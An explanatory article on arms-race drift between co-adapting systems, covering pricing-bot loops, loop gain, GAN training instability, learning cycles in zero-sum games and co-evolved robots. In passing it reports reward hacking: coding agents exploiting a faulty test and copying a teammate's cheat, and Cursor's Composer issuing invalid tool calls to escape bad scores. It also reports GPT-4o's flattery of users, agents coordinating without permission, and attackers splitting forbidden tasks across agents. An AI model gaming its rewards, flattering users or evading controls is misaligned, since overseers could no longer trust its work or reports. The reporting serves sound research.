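# Arms races between AI systems that adapt to one another after deployment

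## What it means for deployed AI systems to adapt to one another

Co-adaptation occurs when two or more systems each change their behaviour in response to changes in the others. Deployed AI systems can co-adapt when one company's program deals repeatedly with someone else's, such as a shop's pricing tool with a rival's, or a hospital's billing tool with an insurer's review tool. If the owners have opposed interests, these interactions can cause arms-race drift, a lasting change in the programs' behaviour that neither owner chose.

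A case from April 2011 shows the mechanism in its simplest form, with two programs that did not learn. A researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook by Peter Lawrence. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

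Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tracked the two listings and worked out their pricing rules. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Slightly undercutting a rival is an ordinary way to be the cheapest, but bordeebook's markup is more unusual. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy to sell and relied on its long record of good ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it would have had to buy the book elsewhere after making a sale, and its price had to cover that purchase.

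Each rule is defensible alone, but together they multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 in each full round of repricing. On the day of the discovery, that price was 1.270589 × $1,730,045.91, or about $2.198 million. Ten rounds would multiply it by 10.78, to $23.7 million. The highest price Eisen recorded, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93, which is within $40 of the result calculated with unrounded multipliers. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), relaying a CNN report, reports that Eisen watched the listings from 8 to 18 April, which is consistent with one round a day.

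On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, the same markup as before. A week later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy and profnath was no longer competing. The starting price is unknown, but at one round a day, a price of $106 would take about 41 days to reach $1.73 million, so the two programs may well have been raising their prices for six weeks before a customer looked.

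### Loop gain, and three ways a loop can go

Loop gain is the factor by which one full round of responses multiplies a party's original change. For the booksellers it was 1.268, so one round would have turned a $1 increase in bordeebook's price into a $1.27 increase. In general, if one party changes its behaviour by an amount d, the other responds with b × d, and the first responds to that with a × b × d, then the loop gain is a × b. After n rounds the original change has become (a × b)ⁿ × d, which grows with each round if the size of a × b is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

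The two pricing rules raised the price only in combination. Profnath's rule, which undercut its rival by 0.17%, pulled prices down on its own, and an inspection of that program would have turned up nothing alarming. But any rival markup above about 0.17% was enough to make prices rise, and Bordeebook's markup was 27%.

When the size of the gain is below 1, the loop settles. If bordeebook had charged $20 plus half of profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.5 × 0.9983, or about 0.5, and a starting price of $100 would have fallen to $69.92, $54.90 and then $47.40, approaching a resting point of $39.93. The $20 is an outside anchor, a quantity that neither program can change. An anchor does not guarantee that the loop settles, because prices would still have climbed without limit if bordeebook had charged $20 plus 1.27 times profnath's price.

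A gain above 1 gives runaway, movement in one direction that feeds on itself. With a negative gain, each response reverses the change that provoked it. For example, suppose a bulk-mail program normally sends 100 messages an hour and a spam filter grows stricter as volume rises. If the program sends 110 one hour, the filter tightens, and the program responds to the extra blocking by cutting back too far, to 92. The filter relaxes and volume rises to 106.4, then falls to 94.9. The gain here is −0.8, and the swings die away. At −1, volume would alternate between 110 and 90 indefinitely. This is cycling, behaviour that keeps returning to earlier states without settling.

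| Loop gain | A change of 10, followed over four rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | Settles |
| 1.268 | 10, 12.7, 16.1, 20.4, 25.9 | Runaway |
| −0.8 | 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1, 4.1 | Overshoots, alternates, settles |
| −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 | Cycles |
| −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 | Swings widen |

A constant gain is a simplification, because a real system's response usually changes with the level it has reached. Budgets run out, volumes cannot fall below zero, and someone eventually notices that a textbook is priced at $23 million. Widening swings that hit such limits often turn into a steady cycle. The gain is still the first thing to ask about, and most remedies for a runaway loop work by lowering it.

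### How a deployed system changes

Bordeebook's prices changed every day under a fixed rule, but AI systems now in use can also change the rule. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sorts the methods by what changes (the model's weights, its prompt and memory, its tools, or the layout of the whole system) and by when it changes (during a task or between tasks). When two systems deal with each other, the speed of adaptation matters most, and it differs between methods by several orders of magnitude.

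The fastest form is in-context adaptation, in which a model's behaviour changes because of what is in its prompt, memory or notes while its weights stay the same. A negotiating agent that has had two offers refused will write a different third offer seconds later. In one experiment, most of the adaptation ended with the conversation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem containing a faulty test and let some of them see a teammate's forbidden workaround marked as accepted. On a fresh problem in the same conversation, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no such example. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% cheated.

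Memory lets a change in an agent's behaviour outlast the conversation. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that answers each query using notes from earlier queries and then updates the notes. Another system, Mem0, extracts the main facts from recent dialogue and decides which to add, merge or delete. Behaviour can therefore change from one task to the next, over minutes or hours, and stay changed until something overwrites the stored entry. A stored log counts as adaptation only if, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, the record takes part in a process of update and reuse. For example, a note that a certain buyer always accepts the second offer counts if the agent consults it before its next dealings with that buyer.

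Owners also change their systems by hand, by rewriting the instructions at the head of every conversation (the system prompt) or by changing a threshold or a pricing rule. This takes hours to days, most of it spent noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please, and staff edited the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

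Retraining on recent data has traditionally been the slowest route. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes helped cause the model's flattery of users. The model had therefore adapted to its users in a way OpenAI did not want, though the company's account shows a change only in the model, not in the users.

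The interval between updates can be far shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, retrains its Composer model on the responses of live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. It also describes a small arms race, though between the model and Cursor's engineers rather than between two AI systems. The training process at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls could never earn a bad score, so the engineers began to count them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write, and the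 engineers had to change the reward again.

A language model that adjusts its own weights in use would make these routes harder to distinguish. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a paper in which a 27-billion-parameter model repaired a fault that the researchers had introduced into it. This was a laboratory result and is not evidence about deployed systems.

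The loop gain measures how much a change grows in each round, and the speed of adaptation determines how long a round takes. At the booksellers' gain, a quantity doubles in just under three rounds. Doubling takes about three days with daily repricing, about fifteen hours if a full round takes five hours, and a few minutes for two agents that revise their notes after every short exchange.

When two parties adapt at very different speeds, a short study can miss the slower party's changes. If a seller's agent adapts within each conversation while the buyer's company retrains its model every three months, a researcher who watches for a week will see one-sided adaptation, in which only one party changes in response to the other. Two years of records from the same pair might show two-sided adaptation. One-sided adaptation is also much easier to document, because researchers with access to one company's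 logs seldom have access to the other's.

### What counts as arms-race drift

Arms-race drift is a lasting change in behaviour that no owner intended and that arises when systems with opposed interests adapt to one another. The booksellers are a marginal case. They competed for the same customer, neither can have wanted a $23 million price, and their programs responded to each other every day. But the programs' rules stayed fixed, and the effect vanished once somebody reset a price. In systems that learn, the rules themselves can change, and resetting one output may not change them back.

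Other processes can look much like mutual adaptation in a company's records. The most common is a model going out of date because the world has changed. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that use machine data to support maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations passed through production over five years. The models had to learn from each new configuration's data without losing accuracy on the old ones. They had no opponent, since Bosch did not change its products to defeat the maintenance forecasts. A model facing an adaptive counterpart also loses accuracy as its inputs shift. The difference is whether the inputs would have shifted even if the model had stayed the same.

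*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, and adds that with simple AI systems it may be hard to speak of any intent to collude. The colluding parties gain while a third party, such as the customer, loses. In an arms race, the parties work against each other and may both end up worse off. One cannot tell from a high price alone whether collusion or an arms race has occurred, and this problem comes up again with pricing programs that learn.

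In Vaid's experiments, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. This kind of copying is not an arms race either, because the agents were imitating a teammate and had no opponent to outdo.

### Equilibrium and instability

Economists usually analyze interactions of this kind by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two firms that both exaggerate in their advertising may be in equilibrium because the first to stop would lose customers, even if both would prefer that neither exaggerated.

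Adaptive systems also may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. For example, one program might inflate one of two entries on a form, A or B, while a checking program can inspect only one entry. If the first program inflates A and the checker inspects A, the first program gains by switching to B. The checker then gains by switching to B, the first program by returning to A, and the checker by returning to A, which restores the starting position. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with even odds, so the checker catches half of the inflated entries. It also catches half over a full cycle of switching, so neither side gains anything on average by switching. Biologists call this pattern Red Queen dynamics, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

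Learning programs can fall into such cycles even when each would do well alone. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which a program estimates the value of each action from trial and error. A single Q-learner converges on the best policy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle indefinitely.

That is part of their case for treating a group of adaptive systems as a physicist treats a moving system, as a set of quantities that change over time under fixed laws. When the agents don't adapt, the quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings. When they do adapt, their strategies are also quantities that change, under laws set by the learning method and by settings such as the size of each update. The booksellers were non-adaptive in this sense, but their loop was still unstable.

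In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems fail. These dynamics include feedback loops, cycles, and changes in the data a system receives because other systems have adapted. They also include chaos, where tiny initial differences lead to very different paths, and phase transitions, where a small outside change shifts the whole group into different behaviour.

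Their main historical example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid heavy automated trading. It is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash does show that trading programs can spread a disturbance within minutes, faster than their supervisors can follow.

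Selection pressures are a separate factor on the list. Training favours some behaviours over others, and so do the people who later decide which systems to keep, copy or drop. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that selecting systems for beating their rivals, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, would favour traits such as deception or spite. They also warn that systems that keep exploiting each other's weaknesses force each other to acquire new abilities, and that this could continue after release.

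Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated game in which cooperation benefited the group and later generations inherited the strategies of successful players. Populations of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations cooperated even less, and erratically. The same selection pressure affected different models differently. However, the experiment used 2024 models in a game, and it tested cooperation rather than an arms race.

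The evidence behind the section on destabilising dynamics is even thinner. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of it comes from small abstract games played by simple learning programs, and they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time. In *New Report*, the summary published alongside the report in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation judged that most of the dynamics covered had not yet emerged.

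The foundation has since revised part of that assessment. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) argues that several of the dangers foreseen in the earlier work have become real. In the incidents behind that claim, agents coordinated without permission, or attackers split a forbidden task among several agents so that no single piece looked harmful. These are failures of unwanted cooperation, and none involves two parties with opposed interests adapting to each other over repeated interactions. They therefore leave the 2025 judgment on destabilising dynamics largely unchanged.

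## Image generators trained against a detector

The best-documented case of two learning systems adapting to each other comes from the training of image generators, before any deployment. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator learns to tell these samples from real photographs. The discriminator's scores determine how the generator changes its pictures, and the discriminator then trains on the new pictures. Researchers can record every update to both networks.

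If both networks are flexible enough, the contest has a Nash equilibrium in which the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator gives every image the same score because it cannot tell real images from generated ones. In practice, training often failed to reach this equilibrium, and much of the work explaining why dates from 2016 to 2018. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps and need no opponent, later became the more common way to generate images. The older results are still relevant here because they show how two learners can circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

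### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one number for each network. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point equals 0, and the generator always outputs a single number, θ. The discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, where a high score marks a suspected fake. Real data always score 0, and the generated sample scores ψθ. The training objective is

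L(θ, ψ) = f(θψ) + f(0)

where f is typically an increasing function. The generator changes θ to lower L, and the discriminator changes ψ to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the output matches the data and the discriminator's scores are flat.

Suppose training starts with the generator at θ = 1 and the discriminator's slope at ψ = 0. The discriminator raises ψ to mark the sample as fake, and the generator responds by moving θ down towards the real data at 0. But ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so the slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, and it pushes θ below 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

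With infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate −ψf′(θψ) and ψ at the rate θf′(θψ). Near the equilibrium, these rates form a linear system with eigenvalues ±f′(0)i. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the pair moves neither toward the equilibrium nor away from it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters trace a circle.

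Actual training takes steps of finite size, and this makes matters worse. With the simplest choice, f(t) = t, and a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates replace θ with θ − 0.1ψ and ψ with ψ + 0.1θ. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

(θ − 0.1ψ)² + (ψ + 0.1θ)² = 1.01 × (θ² + ψ²)

because the cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by about 2.7. A full circle takes about 63 steps. Every half circle, the generator's error changes sign and grows by 17%, which is the pattern of widening swings that a loop gain below −1 produces.

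A smaller step size slows the outward movement but never stops it. If the two networks take turns updating instead of updating together, they stay in a stable cycle. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, studied the error caused by finite steps more generally and found that it can destabilize two-player training.

### Restraining the discriminator

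The circling persists because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero, even when the generator is exactly right. A gradient penalty supplies that push. In the Dirac-GAN it subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, where γ is the penalty weight, so a steep slope now has a cost. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

and their real parts are negative for any positive γ. With f(t) = t and γ = 1, they are −0.5 ± 0.87i. The pair still rotates, but it now spirals inward. The table follows both versions from the same start, with a step size of 0.1.

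| Step | θ and ψ without penalty | Distance from equilibrium | θ and ψ with penalty weight 1 | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03, 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.32, 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 32 | −1.17, −0.06 | 1.17 | −0.19, 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 63 | 1.37, −0.01 | 1.37 | 0.03, −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −1.41, −0.85 | 1.64 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 |

The generator follows the same rule in both versions. Restraining one side is enough to stabilize the pair, because each side's movements depend on the other's.

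A heavier penalty helps only up to a point. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues equal −1. At γ = 10 the slower of the two is about −0.1, so the pair approaches equilibrium roughly a fifth as fast as at γ = 1. A discriminator penalized this heavily barely responds to the generator's errors, so the generator gets little information about how to correct them.

For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalized how sharply the discriminator's score changes when a real image changes slightly. They proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They also trained image models on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution. Training was stable with the penalty, but without it the models soon produced little variety.

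Results from the two-parameter Dirac-GAN don't always apply to real GANs. WGAN-GP, a popular method, fails to converge on it but had already produced good image models. Earlier work had also proved that unpenalized training can converge when the data spread smoothly through the whole space of possible images. The Dirac-GAN represents the harder case, in which real data occupy only a thin slice of that space, as photographs probably do.

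### A test on modern networks

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied convergence under a different objective, the relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. In the two-parameter setting, this changes the objective only by a constant, so the parameters move in the same circles. This proves that training need not converge without a penalty. With a penalty on the discriminator's slope, they proved that training converges from nearby starting points, as in the 2018 result.

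Their experiments showed that penalizing the discriminator's slope only on real images can fail when generated images start out very different from real ones. They used StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations to reproduce. With the penalty on real images only, training diverged early under both the classic loss and the relativistic one, and for the relativistic loss no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The discriminator's slope on generated images had exploded. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so controlling the slope on real images does little to limit it elsewhere. With penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable under both losses.

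Both penalties act on the discriminator, so constraining one side was still enough. But the constraint had to cover the generator's actual outputs, and the local proof did not reveal this requirement.

Huang and colleagues then built a simplified model, R3GAN, and measured its quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). On a standard set of faces it scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN, and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes through its network to generate each image, compared with one for R3GAN. Most of the gain came from newer network designs. In shorter development runs, the new loss improved the score of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and the redesign lowered it further to 7.05. The researchers credit stable training with making the redesign possible. They had not tested the model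 on large-scale generation of images from text.

### Mode collapse

A GAN can also fail by producing too little variety, a problem called mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, such as all the images of one digit. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains how training the two networks against each other can cause this. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output on the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to classify that point as fake, and the generator moves to another. The same pattern occurs in the earlier example of a program that inflates entry A or B while a checker inspects one of them.

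Metz and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on data that formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved from one to the next without ever settling. A GAN trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly, passing through a series of digit-like shapes. The generator's movement among the clusters in response to the discriminator was visible only in the sequence of outputs. At any single moment, it might have looked as if the generator had simply failed to learn the other clusters.

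Their remedy, unrolling, simulates the discriminator's next few updates before each generator update and works out how they would depend on it. Crowding onto one point then benefits the generator less, because the simulated discriminator has already learned to reject that point. With ten simulated updates, the generator's output spread over all eight clusters. On a version of the 1,000-combination digit task, with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of combinations produced rose from about 31 to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it rose from 628 to 817.

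Unrolling gives the generator information about how the discriminator would react to a change in the generator. Training the discriminator more between the generator's updates makes it a stronger opponent but doesn't provide that information. The extra training can also stall learning, because a discriminator much stronger than the generator stops providing a useful signal.

A generator can lose variety even when training settles instead of cycling. In the digit experiment by Huang and colleagues, training with the classic loss and both penalties was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. With the relativistic loss, it produced all of them. The researchers attribute the difference to the classic loss training the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. A generator can then succeed by moving all its samples just across a single boundary,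 wherever that is easiest. The relativistic loss rules out that solution by comparing each generated image with a real one.

### Cycling and averages in zero-sum games

GANs are one example of a wider result about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied learners that favour the actions with the highest payoffs so far, with a smoothing term that keeps them from committing entirely to one. Such a learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average payoff is at least as high as if it had played the best single strategy throughout.

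When two of these learners play a zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires both to mix all their actions, their play is almost always recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. It never settles, but the time averages of the players' strategies converge to the equilibrium. In the A-or-B example, the share of inflated entries that are A's would keep rising above and falling below one half, while its long-run average approached one half. Someone with only annual averages might conclude that the two programs had reached equilibrium. Low regret doesn't show that play has settled either, because stable, cycling and even chaotic systems can all achieve it.

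If the game has only one equilibrium and each player uses a single fixed action there, the same learners converge to it instead of cycling.

A small change to the learning rule can make play itself converge. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) used optimistic updates, in which each learner doubles its latest gradient (the direction and size of the change that would help it most) and subtracts the previous one. This amounts to assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just has. In the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t and a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 1% per step, whereas ordinary updates increase it by 1%.

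Daskalakis and colleagues proved convergence for games in which each player's payoff is linear in its own parameters. In a simple test, a generator had to learn the centre of a cloud of points, at (3, 4). Optimistic training reached the centre, while ordinary training circled it and was correct only on average. Optimistic training also came consistently closer to the true distribution than ordinary methods on a harder task, generating DNA sequences. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) extended the convergence proof to some games with more complicated payoffs, though not to neural networks in general. Engineers can also train each network against saved earlier opponents or update the two at unequal speeds, as later sections describe.

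### How far the analogy with deployment goes

A GAN is not a case of arms-race drift, because one engineer owns both networks, intends them to change, and chooses their objective, learning rates and order of updates. Deployed systems usually have separate owners who don't share that intention or those choices. GANs therefore provide evidence about a mechanism, and some of that evidence applies to deployed systems better than the rest.

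The tendency to cycle carries over fairly well. In the proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, the players can use different smoothing terms and need not know the rules of the game, or even that they are playing one. The result also holds for networks of competitors in which each pair plays a zero-sum game. Its main limitation is that it assumes directly opposed interests. It does not cover games with shared costs, such as a long dispute in which a hospital and an insurer both lose money.

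The remedies are more fragile. Optimistic updates work because the opponent trains in a similar way and its next move resembles its last, so old information quickly causes trouble. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, analysed Matching Pennies, a two-player game with the same structure as the A-or-B example, in a version that places no limits on the players' strategies. They showed that the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks according to the sign of

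m − n + 1/2

where m is the delay in rounds and n is the weight that a learner gives to its prediction. Standard optimistic learners use n = 1, so without delay the value is −1/2 and play converges. A delay of a single round makes it +1/2, the same as for learners that make no prediction at all, and play diverges.

Convergence returns if the prediction weight exceeds the delay, but the learners must then take smaller steps. With a delay of ten rounds, the proof requires a learning rate 66 times smaller than with no delay. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) later calculated how long convergence can take. With ordinary one-step prediction, doubling a long delay multiplies the guaranteed time by about 32. Predicting further ahead reduces that factor to a little over four. Both papers assume that the two players use the same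 method and face the same delay, which separate owners would have to arrange.

Noisy feedback also slows learners down, because when an opponent is close to equilibrium, all of a player's actions give almost the same payoff, which leaves the player little to learn from. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies players who cannot communicate and who observe only their own noisy payoffs. It measures how much a player could still gain by exploiting the other's strategy. After T rounds, the best guarantee on this gain shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) for the strategies the players are currently using, compared with T^(−1/2) for their strategies averaged over all rounds. Cutting the gain to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds for current strategies, and about 100 times as many for averages.

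Much of this handicap disappears when each side can observe the other's actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) presents a method that restores the faster convergence rate for actual play in that setting. Both rates describe algorithms designed to converge, but few owners of deployed systems choose their update rules for that purpose. Unrolling requires even more information, since it needs a working copy of the opponent's learning process.

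The gradient penalty looks like the easiest remedy to apply in other arms races, since one owner could use it without the other's agreement. But that owner must know where the penalized system should end up. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty pulls the discriminator's slope ψ towards zero, which is correct because a discriminator facing a perfect generator should give every input the same score. If the engineer had wrongly expected a final slope of 0.5 and penalized departures from it with a weight of 1, the slope would change at the rate θ − (ψ − 0.5). The pair would stop cycling and come to rest at ψ = 0 and θ = −0.5, leaving the generator's output permanently wrong.

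GAN training also has an outside reference, a set of photographs already labelled as real. An insurer, by contrast, may never find out which of the claims its checking program approved were exaggerated, and it has no formula for how strict the program should eventually be.

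## Programs evolved to defeat each other

Each network in a GAN follows a gradient, but opponents can also adapt to each other through selection alone. Variants arise more or less at random, and those that do best against the current opponents leave the most copies. Biologists described such arms races in the 1970s, and computer scientists later ran them with simulated robots and small programs. In 2026, researchers had a language model write the variants.

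### Arms races in biology

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published *A New Evolutionary Law*. The paper used data on how long 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted to argue that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Among organisms of a given kind, an old group was as likely to die out as a young one. If each of N₀ groups has a constant risk δ of extinction per million years, about N₀e^(−δt) survive after t million years. With δ = 0.1, half disappear in the first 6.9 million years and half of the survivors in the next 6.9 million.

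This was puzzling, because natural selection should make a long-lived group better adapted and therefore safer. Van Valen explained it with the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species must keep changing just to hold its position, because its environment consists largely of other species that are adapting too. Later researchers disputed the fossil evidence for the law, but the hypothesis has outlasted it. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of a forest in which every tree grows taller to outreach its neighbours. On average the trees still gather the same sunlight, but they put far more resources into their trunks.

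Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described how an adaptation in one lineage can provoke a counter-adaptation in another, and how this can escalate if it happens in both directions. They thought such a race might end with one side driving the other to extinction, or with one side reaching its optimum and preventing the other from reaching its own. Both sides might also reach a local optimum, as with flowers and bees, or the race might cycle indefinitely. The resources an adaptation requires often determine where an optimum lies. A tree, for example, gains nothing from growing taller once the extra trunk uses more energy than the extra light provides.

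Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the life-dinner principle, after a remark in Aesop that the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses may still breed, so selection should act more strongly on rabbits and they should adapt faster. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that the stakes are reversed with parasites, because a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses usually suffers only some reduction in fitness.

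The principle holds only if all else is equal. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, measured the strength of selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a slight improvement in an animal's chances in an encounter. In their model, selection acts more strongly on prey only if

b < m(ap)² / R

where a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, p is the probability that an attack succeeds, and R is the number of prey per predator. The predator's sensitivity to starvation is b, and m is the predators' death rate from unrelated causes divided by that of the prey.

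Suppose that in two short-lived species each predator attacks once a month and succeeds half the time, that b is 0.1, and that other causes kill both species at a rate of 0.1 a month. With equal numbers of predators and prey, an animal that improves its own odds by one percentage point lengthens its expected life by 1.7% if it is prey and by 1.3% if it is a predator. With ten prey per predator, the prey's gain falls to 0.7%, because each prey animal rarely meets a predator, while the predator's gain stays at 1.3%. The predators now face stronger selection than the prey, even though they still lose only a meal when an attack fails. McLean and colleagues call this the rare-enemy principle. Applied to companies, it suggests that an owner's incentive to adapt to a counterpart depends on how often the two deal with each other, as well as on how much the owner loses when a dealing goes against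 it.

### What went wrong in artificial co-evolution

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. Competitive co-evolution usually uses two populations and scores each program by its contests against members of the other population. Researchers hoped that the programs would improve steadily because their opponents, rather than a human, would supply harder and harder problems.

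In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano evolved two populations of 100 small wheeled robots against each other, mostly in simulation. The predators had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but sensed objects only within 3 to 4 centimetres. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit, and otherwise the prey scored 1. Each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations, and the 20 most successful robots in each population each produced five offspring with random changes. In all ten runs, the two populations went through the same repeating cycle of strategies.

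| Predators | Prey | Who does better | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | Stay still near a wall | Predators, which reach the prey before it escapes | Prey start to move fast |
| Chase | Move fast | Prey, which outrun the predators | Predators start to wait |
| Wait, and attack only when the prey comes close | Move fast | Predators, which let the prey come to them | Prey return to staying still |
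| Wait, and attack only when the prey comes close | Stay still near a wall | Prey, because the two never meet | Predators return to chasing |

The strategies were loose classes of behaviour, and each beat its rival only with some probability, but the loop was recognizable. In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and returned at generations 58 and 98. Nolfi and Floreano also tested each generation's best robots against the best opponents of every generation (see the section on detection). Averaged over the ten runs, performance did not rise in 100 generations. Repeating the experiment with physical robots produced much the same dynamics.

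Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, traced this kind of failure to "intransitive superiority", in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Each step looks like an improvement, but the population revisits the same strategies. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) mentions a natural example, a cycle that biologists found in populations of side-blotched lizards. According to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), intransitivity is hard to eliminate, particularly in games with many strategies, but it sometimes helps by keeping a population from settling on one strategy too early. Without some damping force, strictly competitive populations can circle indefinitely, as the two parameters of the Dirac-GAN do.

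Co-evolution can also stop because one side becomes too strong, a problem called disengagement. If the predators catch every prey robot, all the prey score 0, and choosing the "best" 20 is the same as choosing at random. An overly strong discriminator stalls a GAN in the same way. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one population. One remedy is competitive fitness sharing, which *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) attributes to Rosin and Belew. This method gives a program more credit for beating an opponent that few others can beat, so small differences in ability still affect the scores.

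A less visible failure is forgetting, in which programs lose the ability to beat an earlier opponent as they evolve. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists it alongside overspecialization, in which a program learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest. Neither failure necessarily lowers a program's current score if the opponents it can no longer beat have left the contest.

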